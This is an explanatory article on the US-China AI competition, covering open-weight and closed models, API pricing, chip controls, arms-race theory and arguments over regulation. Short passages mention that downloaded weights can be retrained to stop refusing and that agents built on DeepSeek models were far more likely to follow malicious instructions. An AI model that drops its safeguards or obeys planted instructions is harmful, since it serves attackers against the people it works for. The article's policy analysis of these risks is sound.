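# The AI race between the United States and China: open and closed models, falling prices and safety testing

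## What the contest is about and who takes part

The AI race between the United States and China is a competition, mostly between companies, to build the most capable artificial intelligence models and get people to use them. American companies tend to sell access to their best models and keep them on servers they control. Many Chinese companies publish their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them, and they charge less for access to their own servers. Officials in Washington call the competition a race, and sometimes an arms race, but a number of researchers reject both terms. They disagree partly about facts and partly because people use a few terms loosely.

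### Models, tokens and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The term has no agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes. Some governments define it by the amount of computation used in training, while other definitions depend on what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses the term to mean particularly capable general-purpose AI. If capability defines the frontier, a model can fall behind it within months as better ones are released. In late November 2026 the leading public model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. It scored 65 points on an index that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions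 are under threat*.

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published those of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them weights, on July 27, 2026. Developers anywhere may download, run and adapt it, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, stays on machines that its developer controls or licenses, and customers see only its answers.

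In *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington research institute Brookings, former White House technology official R. David Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant meal and an open one to the recipe. The comparison slightly overstates how open most open-weight models are. Users can run and adapt the published weights, but the developer may still keep the training data and methods secret. Edelman makes this qualification himself, and it is why "open-weight" and "open source" are not synonyms.

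The difference between open and closed models matters for safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. These include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. The developer of a closed model can apply all of these and change them quickly. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine has no account for the developer to monitor, and can retrain the model to stop refusing.

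Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Developers usually charge for it by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. Software sends requests to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another without a person typing into a chat window. Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* that in August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba charged overseas users of its Qwen3.8-Max API $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. At those prices, sending the model a 7,500-word document (about 10,000 input tokens) and receiving a 750-word summary (about 1,000 output tokens) costs roughly 2.6 cents.

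Compute is the chips and processing capacity used for training and inference. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20, 2026 that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under license, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Comparisons of the two countries often refer to the capability lag, the time between one group reaching a level of measured performance and another group matching it. Distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", may shorten that lag.

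### The laboratories

American laboratories mostly keep their best models closed, while Chinese laboratories have mostly published theirs, with exceptions on both sides. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first since GPT-2. Its geopolitical reason, quoted in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), was that open models made in the United States would help spread "democratic AI rails".

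Alibaba, by contrast, has recently become less open. It had released more than 460 open models in its Qwen family by August 2026, according to a Qwen team figure cited by Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*. But in November it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, and promised to make smaller versions available soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Other Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Tencent, have kept publishing models but reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest ones before release, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

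| Laboratory | Models | How it releases them (to late November 2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT, gpt-oss | Closed flagship models; two open-weight models in August 2025 | Xinhua; *The End of the Foundation Model Era* |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude | Closed; Mythos Preview goes only to selected organizations, for defensive security work | Ding and Anderson |
| Google (US) | Gemini, Gemma | Closed Gemini models; open Gemma models, the latest in April 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
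| Meta (US) | Llama, among others | Has published open models, with 227 million downloads in six months of 2026 | Zhang |
| Thinking Machines Lab (US) | Inkling | Small open-weight model in November 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek | Open-weight | Ding and Anderson |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen | Many open-weight models; latest flagship without weights | The Straits Times |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi | Open-weight, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring open-weight model | Tom's Hardware |
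| Zhipu AI, or Z.ai (China) | GLM | Open-weight GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after security reviews | Ding and Anderson |
| Tencent (China) | Hunyuan, or Hy | Hy4 in November 2026, with reduced cyber functions | Ding and Anderson |
| MiniMax (China) | MiniMax | Announced in August 2026 that it would open its new model | Zhang |

### The two governments

According to Brookings, private money drives American AI, while state planning drives Chinese AI. Kyle Chan, a China technology specialist there, cites estimates that spending on data centers and computing infrastructure in the United States will reach at least a trillion dollars in 2027.

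The US government decides which chips China may buy. On November 16, 2026, it moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The government is also a customer of the AI laboratories. President Trump opposes international regulation of AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence", or SI.

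When the United States and China set up regular talks in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements.

The Chinese State Council's plan of July 2017 described AI as a focus of international competition and aimed for China to lead the world in it by 2030. In August 2025, another document called for AI agents and "intelligent terminals" to pass 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The laboratories are still commercial companies that raise capital and compete hard with one another, though regulators can intervene heavily in their business. In October 2026, for instance, the Ministry of Commerce proposed to ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure, and its draft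 could also restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models, according to Ding and Anderson.

The governments also differ on international rules. Xi Jinping promoted a world AI organization based in China at the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit, while the United States refuses to regulate AI through international bodies (Dawn, *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*).

### What scholars mean by an arms race

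In an arms race, each state builds up its military strength because its rival does. The usual example is Britain and Germany before 1914. Germany enlarged its navy, Britain built more battleships in response, and the building continued until the First World War.

The standard explanation is the security dilemma, a term that the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. A state that feels unsafe strengthens its forces. Its neighbor cannot be sure what the new forces are for, so it must prepare for the worst and arms too. The first state is now poorer and no safer, which can happen even if neither government wanted a fight. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defense and states cannot tell each other's offensive preparations from defensive ones. Arms races are then likely and cooperation is unlikely. If neither condition holds,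 a state can protect itself without alarming others, and the dilemma more or less disappears.

Many writers use "spiral model" as another name for the security dilemma, but it is useful to separate them. The security dilemma is the situation states are in, while the spiral is what happens over time as each round of arming confirms the other side's fears and leads to the next. The alternative to the spiral model is the deterrence model, which assumes that the rival is greedy instead of afraid. The two models imply opposite policies, because restraint reassures a frightened rival but encourages a greedy one. Outside observers often cannot tell which kind of rival a state faces, and the state's own leaders may not be able to either.

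Charles Glaser argues that many arms races wasted resources and made war more likely, but that a state seeking only security may be right to race in some circumstances, such as when its power is declining and it faces a rising adversary.

The contest is more like an arms race than a sporting race. An arms race has no finish line where someone wins and everybody stops, and the two sides compete out of fear of each other. Success depends on each side's position relative to the other, so a lead can always be lost.

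Many people in American AI laboratories believe the race has a finish line. They call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system capable of basically any cognitive task that humans can do. Edelman doubts that anyone will notice when the line is crossed, and adds that one could argue a form of AGI already exists.

Jervis's condition about telling offense from defense seems to fit AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the capabilities that help defenders in cybersecurity and biosecurity may also speed up attackers, so a foreign government learns little about intentions from the existence of a powerful model. It is much harder to say whether AI gives attackers a lasting advantage.

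### Three contests under one word

The contest over military AI comes closest to an arms race in the scholarly sense. Armed forces want AI for weapons, intelligence and command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, explains in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's People's Liberation Army hopes to decide and act faster than its adversaries. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi asked for AI to always remain under human control, which is broader and vaguer than the agreement Bessent described.

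Companies compete to build the best frontier models, and benchmark scores are the usual measure of who is ahead. They compete with companies in their own country as well as in the other. Chan describes American laboratories as racing one another to AGI, and Anthropic would still be competing with OpenAI if every Chinese laboratory closed.

The contest over economic adoption is partly about how quickly factories, hospitals and government offices at home start using AI, which Chan regards as China's main goal. It is also about whose models people abroad build on. Zhang reports figures from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face showing that Qwen models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months of 2026, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's open models. Downloads are a crude measure, since one automated system can fetch the same file many times and closed models have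 no downloads to count.

These contests overlap, because the same general-purpose model can serve an army, top a benchmark and run a call center. But a country can lead in one contest and trail in another, and a policy that helps in one may not help in the others. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum uses the language of the military contest when he says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". According to Ryan Hass, who hosts the Brookings podcast, the administration often uses such language to justify more energy production and lighter regulation of AI companies. Those policies affect the commercial contests at least as much as the military one.

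### Two races to the bottom

"Race to the bottom" has a similar problem. It sometimes refers to sellers cutting prices to match their rivals, which shrinks margins, but "price war" is a clearer name for that. According to Xinhua, for example, Moonshot priced the Kimi K3 API at a third of the rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase in its other sense, to mean a situation in which competition drives actors to gradually reduce safety precautions, quality standards or oversight to gain an advantage. For example, a laboratory might cut a month of testing because a rival is about to release a model.

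Customers gain from a price war, at least while it lasts. When safety standards erode, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything. Either can happen without the other, but a price war may also weaken safety standards if laboratories with thin margins spend less on testing. Whether they do requires separate evidence.

### Chronology

- **July 20, 2017:** China's State Council issues its Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.
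- **October 2022:** The United States announces export controls on advanced chips for AI.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek publishes the weights of its R1 model.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI releases gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models.
- **November 2025:** Xi promotes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
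- **July 27, 2026:** Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3.
- **September 25, 2026:** The White House announces a US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.
- **November 16, 2026:** The United States restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
- **November 19, 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.

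## The case that the United States must stay ahead

Supporters of this view believe that advanced AI will largely decide which country is the most powerful, and that the United States must not lose its lead over China. This has been official policy since July 23, 2025, when the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), he said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins".

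### Five premises

Holders rarely set the argument out in full, but it has roughly these steps:

1. Advanced AI gives a country great military and economic power.
2. An early lead can compound, because AI speeds up AI research.
3. The American lead is small.
4. China will not stop.
5. A world that runs on Beijing's systems would be worse than one that runs on American systems.

If all five are true, the United States should stay ahead, and any delay is expensive.

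The White House expects AI to bring power through markets as well as weapons. In its plan, quoted by Asia Times, it predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits", and it compares the contest to the space race. An ecosystem is the chips, data centers, models and applications that work together, and customers who have built on one tend to stay with it. On the military side, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, told a House committee in April 2026 that Iran had attacked American forces with weapons systems powered by Chinese AI technology. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) cites a Washington Post article on Chinese firms that market intelligence about American forces, but this does not show that frontier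 models decide battles.

The idea that a lead compounds comes from the use of AI to build AI. A model that writes code and runs experiments speeds up its developer's work, including work on the next model, which speeds it up further. Mahmood praises the foresight of "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay series in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers could compress many years of progress into one. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage: a lead in technology and other resources so large that its owner could dominate the world. Trump's slogan makes sense if AI offers such an advantage, but it is much harder to defend if AI is more like electricity, which made many countries richer and never had a single winner.

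Mahmood estimated in April that the United States led China by about seven months, while Trump said in November that China was "one year behind us". If the lead is six to nine months, a three-month pause in the United States alone would use up between a third and a half of it. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) report in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, defended minimal regulation in mid-September, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google's AI division had endorsed a coordinated slowdown.

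Mahmood argues that China will not stop, citing its 2030 target, which an American intelligence assessment from March 2026 describes as world dominance in AI. Trump told reporters in May that Xi Jinping had described the two countries as "fighting for it" (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi*), though this is Trump's version of a private conversation. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that in September he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. This evidence suggests that China would keep going if the United States paused alone, but it doesn't establish what China would do if the United States proposed that both countries stop.

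### The risk of racing and the risk of losing

AI may itself be dangerous, so anyone who makes this argument must also believe that falling behind China is the greater danger. The five premises leave out this belief.

Trump argued for staying ahead in a television interview that CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) dates to November 8, five days after his party lost both houses of Congress. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he said, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He also said that he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position". *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) describes this as a possible softening, since he had previously preferred to let technology companies police themselves. But he also called the danger "not nearly as real" as people say,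 according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026), a belief that makes the race easier to justify.

His other reason was that China "has no guardrails". The interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that in China whatever Xi says goes. Trump had made Douthat's point in September, telling Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. China's proposed ban on exporting dangerous AI tools also counts against the claim. A better version would be that foreigners cannot check what restraints Chinese laboratories are under, or rely on those restraints to last.

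### Two channels of harm

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the most detailed case for fearing Chinese systems. Its *Red Lines* (2026), published on June 12, covers seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. It describes two ways their models could harm the United States.

One risk is that the Chinese state will use AI directly. The armed forces can use it to fight and to hack, and CNAS is also concerned about biological weapons. The security services can use it for censorship, surveillance, espionage and influence campaigns, while industrial planners can use it to dominate whole sectors. CNAS says that Chinese AI systems already power cyber campaigns against American infrastructure. It argues that private ownership offers little protection, because the Party does not tolerate independent centers of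 power and a Chinese company could hardly refuse its demands.

The other is dependence on exported systems, which can do damage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Around the Lunar New Year in February 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5, an open-weight model compatible with Huawei chips that scored just behind leading American models on popular coding tests. Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba followed within weeks. A developing country that builds its public services on cheap models like these may later find it costly to switch, which gives Beijing leverage. CNAS adds that the models have security flaws and carry the Party's ideology, more so with each new release. It cites a US government evaluation from September 2025 in which agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on American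 models.

That figure is more than a year old, and it describes a weakness that any criminal could exploit without Beijing's help. The leverage also depends on how a customer gets the model. A Chinese company can raise the price of its API or cut off access, but nobody can take back weights that a foreign ministry has already downloaded. The ministry would still depend on China for the next version.

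CNAS dislikes the word "race". It argues that relative rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks, and that policymakers should ask what Chinese systems can already do. A Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is a threat even if an American model is better. This is a useful correction, and a problem for anyone who thinks winning will make the country safe, because China could always stay a year behind and still reach every capability the United States fears.

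### The policies that follow

If time is short, the United States should build quickly. The administration's *AI Action Plan* contains more than 90 federal actions, and on the day it was released Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centers. In the November interview he said every new center now builds its own power supply. His claim responds to a common complaint about electricity bills, though many towns still try to keep data centers out.

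If rules slow AI development, staying ahead calls for light regulation. Trump objects to international rules for the same reason, warning that they could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). The plan is less one-sided than the speeches. Its priorities include model evaluations, biosecurity and research into how models work, according to a summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

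Having few general rules can also leave a government free to act against particular AI companies, which might well prefer published rules. The administration barred Anthropic from government work as a security risk, and a federal judge ruled the move illegal, according to Yeni Şafak. Trump said in November that the Justice Department had told the head of a big AI company, whom he would not name, to get ready for jail.

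The fear of dependence also drives export policy. A second order from July 2025 promotes foreign sales of the whole American "technology stack", on the theory that countries that build on American systems will not build on Chinese ones. On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners, including India, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. Buyers may notice that relying on American suppliers could give those suppliers leverage over them too.

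The remaining option is to slow China down, and chips are the obvious place to start. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese entities together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google.

### The dispute over chips

People who hold this view disagree most over whether to sell chips to China. Early in Trump's second term, his administration promoted chip exports, according to Mint's *How America's dizzying AI strategy plays into China's hands*. A year later, his officials were warning that Chinese laboratories were using stolen technology to close the gap, and they were considering a ban on Chinese models.

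The argument for selling American chips is that customers who can get them have less reason to pay for developing Chinese ones. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times opinion column named after Nvidia's chief executive, defends the old practice of letting Chinese developers rent advanced chips in data centers outside China. It argues that this drew business away from Chinese chip factories and gave the United States a chance to monitor the data going in and out. But the column also cites a Reuters report that renewed controls on chips and distillation had slowed Chinese progress within weeks, the result that supporters of controls want.

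Both sides want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about which lead to protect. Those who would restrict chip sales want to protect a lead of months in AI models. The columnist says he prefers long-term technological leadership to fleeting advantages. The right choice depends largely on how soon AI becomes decisive. If that happens within two or three years, it hardly matters whether China has a strong chip industry in 2035. If it takes decades, a ban that pushes China into building one could be a serious mistake.

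### Whether a short lead can last

The weakest premise is that a lead of a few months will compound into a lasting one. Mahmood's own figures cast some doubt on this premise, because the seven-month lag is an average since 2023 and he describes it as remarkably consistent. AI was already helping programmers in those years, so the gap should have grown if leads compounded easily.

The logic also has a problem. Suppose an American laboratory builds a model that doubles the speed of research, and its Chinese rival is six months behind. In those six months the Americans do what used to be a year's work, so the gap in capability doubles. Then the Chinese laboratory gets a similar model and covers the same ground in six months, which leaves it still six months behind. The lead would become lasting only if the Americans used the wider gap to stop their rival from catching up, or if the rival got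 less out of the same technology.

The United States has had a temporary monopoly on a powerful technology before. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested one in August 1949. Being the only nuclear power for those four years did not give the United States lasting control over the Soviet Union.

Supporters of this view can answer that AI, unlike an atomic bomb, may help to design its successor. They can answer the six-month example by pointing out that automated researchers run on chips, so a country with far fewer chips can run fewer of them and gets a smaller boost from the same model. This makes chip controls central to the argument, because without a lasting advantage in compute there is little reason to expect the lead to grow.

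Mahmood replies that China keeps up by copying. He thinks independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a steady lag, whereas distillation naturally would. Anthropic reported that Chinese companies had extracted more than 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a case of more ordinary theft, a jury in January 2026 convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets. On this account, copying has kept the American lead from compounding. Mahmood wants Congress to set up a task force against distillation, let the Pentagon impose minimum security standards on every American AI laboratory, and protect employees who report security holes.

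The reply has some force, though Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds China up. If Chinese laboratories advance by copying American models, American laboratories that build faster without preventing copying also help China, and slower American progress would give China less to copy. *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China*, a scholar's article in Homeland Security Newswire, concludes that slowing AI in the United States would slow it in China too. Compulsory security standards are also a form of regulation, so Mahmood's remedies are hard to reconcile with the demand for as few rules as possible.

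A more modest argument for staying ahead is that even a temporary lead gives defenders time. If American models can find dangerous software flaws seven months before Chinese ones can, defenders have seven months to fix them in hospitals, banks and power grids. That is a good reason to want a lead, and to use some of that time for repairs and testing before rushing to build the next model.

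## The case that the two countries are not running one race

Critics of the race story make three claims. Some China specialists say Beijing wants something different from AI than American laboratories do. Some legal scholars say nobody can win a race with no finish line. Several AI policy researchers say talk of a race helps to bring one about and gives companies an argument against regulation. A reader can accept one claim without the others. For instance, China might have little interest in AGI even if AGI were a finish line.

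### What Beijing wants from AI

Kyle Chan argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. To save computing power, they quantize their models, storing each model's numbers in a less precise format. Chan says this can halve the memory that Alibaba's Qwen models need without making them worse, and Moonshot has built quantization into training. The physical products include delivery drones, humanoid robots and a ByteDance phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself. On the Brookings podcast in June 2026, Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He meant that its leaders expect AI to transform the economy but are not betting on a machine that can do everything people can.

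China's policy documents mostly support his view. "AI Plus", the August 2025 plan that set the adoption targets of 70 and 90 percent, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). The March 2026 five-year plan mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a human-level mind. The same plan makes "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles, a target industry. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

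The two countries also spend on very different scales. In 2024 private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States and $9.3 billion into AI in China, a ratio of nearly twelve to one, according to figures in Abiri (2025), *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. These figures are comparable, but they exclude state investment. The state-owned Bank of China, for example, has announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion), according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. That total is not comparable with China's $9.3 billion, because it covers a different year and counts spending by companies rather than money from investors.

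Low spending does not show that China lacks interest in AGI. Chan himself says export controls and tighter budgets have pushed Chinese companies toward efficiency, and a country that badly wanted AGI but could not get enough chips might also spend little and focus on efficiency.

China's handling of American chips is better evidence. When the United States relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's H200, China limited imports to protect its own chip industry. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written in spring 2026, says that recent remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested China had not bought any. A government that expected AGI to decide everything within a few years would be unlikely to turn down the best chips on offer. A government that expected a long contest might turn them down to avoid depending on a rival, so this is evidence against a sprint but not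 against a longer race.

Some of China's best laboratories do talk about AGI. Chan names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to his claim, and Transformer adds the head of Zhipu. These three companies account for much of China's frontier AI work, so the claim describes the government better than it describes the laboratories.

Chinese leaders also use the language of competition. Abiri reports that Xi told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025, Xi called AI a strategic technology. Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States. But in 2025 Xi asked for mastery of high-end chips and basic software, and the official headline on his remarks stressed self-reliance and practical applications. So Xi does want China to compete,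 but apparently not in a race to AGI.

If Graylin is right, a country that concentrates on adoption could gain a military advantage even while trailing on every benchmark. The People's Liberation Army doesn't need AGI to make faster decisions. Graylin argues that armed forces benefit less from the newest model than from one they have tested, certified and built into their operations. He cites reports that American forces planned operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude, because security approval can take more than a year. He says Chinese agencies face far fewer delays.

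### What would show that Beijing had entered a race for AGI

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They note that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls used in the nuclear arms race.

The clearest sign of a Chinese state project to build AGI would be a move to pool computing power. China's chips are scattered among competing companies, and such a project would probably have to bring many of them together. Transformer reports no concerted move to do this and calls it a necessary condition for a serious state effort. Other signs would be a deadline and a budget for AGI in the government's plans, where it now promises only to explore AGI, or a decision to let its laboratories buy every foreign chip they could get, at the expense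 of Chinese chipmakers.

Greater secrecy would be another sign of a race, and China has taken some steps toward it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. Export rules that China's Commerce Ministry proposed in October 2026 could keep "world-leading" models in the country, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship in November. Each step has a more ordinary explanation. Beijing may fear spying or the spread of hacking tools, and Alibaba may simply want customers to pay.

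A secret program could also exist without public signs of it. A large one would need chips and electricity in quantities that are hard to hide, but a small one might go unnoticed for some time. Beijing could also draw on existing laboratories. Graylin stresses that Chinese laboratories are commercial rivals, but he also says the state can direct them when it sees critical national interests at stake. The state has already pushed some of the leading ones to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

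### A contest without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, accept that the two countries compete but object to the idea that either can win. The space race had an obvious end when Americans planted a flag on the Moon, but military AI is a steady accumulation of capabilities with no last step. A country could win for good only by using its lead to disable its rival permanently, through conquest, destruction or a credible threat of annihilation. Arbel and Tokson say officials should tell the public if that is what they mean by winning.

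The absence of a finish line matters for regulation. Suppose a testing rule delays every American model by a month. If the first country to build AGI will control the future, the United States could lose everything because of that delay, and very few safety benefits would justify it. If leads come and go, the United States loses some sales and some military advantage. The government can then weigh those losses against the accidents the rule prevents, as it does for medicines and power plants. Arbel and Tokson complain that talk of a race turns marginal benefits into "categorical imperatives". One of their examples is Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system does not do what people intend.

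Their argument depends on leads being short. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Competitors could tell where to put their effort just from knowing that the approach worked. Graylin makes a similar point about the commercial contest. The most popular model in the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025, according to usage data. He prefers to speak of a platform race, in which countries compete to have others build on their technology and several can do well at once.

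Arbel and Tokson concede that stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips, have stayed in a few hands for decades. But they argue that those leads depend on factories, capital and practical know-how, while AI knowledge spreads through papers, products and people who change jobs. This argument is only partly convincing, because AI runs on chips made with extreme ultraviolet lithography. Algorithms may leak within months, but a lead in computing power could last much longer.

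This view is hardest to defend when it comes to superintelligence. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that the first country to reach AGI would have a nearly permanent advantage. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave even odds or better that, after AI overtakes humans at most tasks, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years.

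Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would pull far ahead of its rivals. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. They accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but argue that building it before anyone knows how to control it would be "collective suicide with extra steps". They may well be right, but a reason not to cross the finish line doesn't show that the race lacks one.

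The disagreement may depend on whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that advanced AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. A country that could do this might win the race. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI could still deter the leader from attacking it.

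### The race as an argument against regulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a bargain in which governments give up safety oversight now to win an unassailable lead and write the rules afterward. He says the bargain makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

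He argues that all three fail. His argument against the second relies partly on evidence from other industries, including a review which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This evidence is helpful but limited, because a delay that hardly matters to a cement maker could matter a great deal to a laboratory whose rivals release new models every few weeks. He is also too quick to credit environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD.

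There is much better evidence that companies use China to argue against rules. Transformer gives several examples:

- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing before the release of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
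- In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in a request to loosen copyright limits on training data.

OpenAI had made this argument before. In 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs the company, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

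These examples show that the story is useful to companies, but it could still be true. Companies also draw opposite conclusions from it. Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips for China.

The argument doesn't always succeed either. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the ban never became law. Companies may have done a lot to spread the story of a race, but it no longer depends on them. By September 2026, when the heads of several leading companies endorsed a coordinated slowdown, the White House was citing the race to argue against them.

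### Whether the story creates the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University holds the strongest version of the political claim. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the narrative of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He sees the race to AGI as one between American companies, and titled an article for The Wire China *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. He calls the fiction dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling.

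Arbel and Tokson think this could happen through the security dilemma. The spiral would start when Washington mistakenly believed that Beijing was racing, and Beijing's response would then look like proof that Washington was right.

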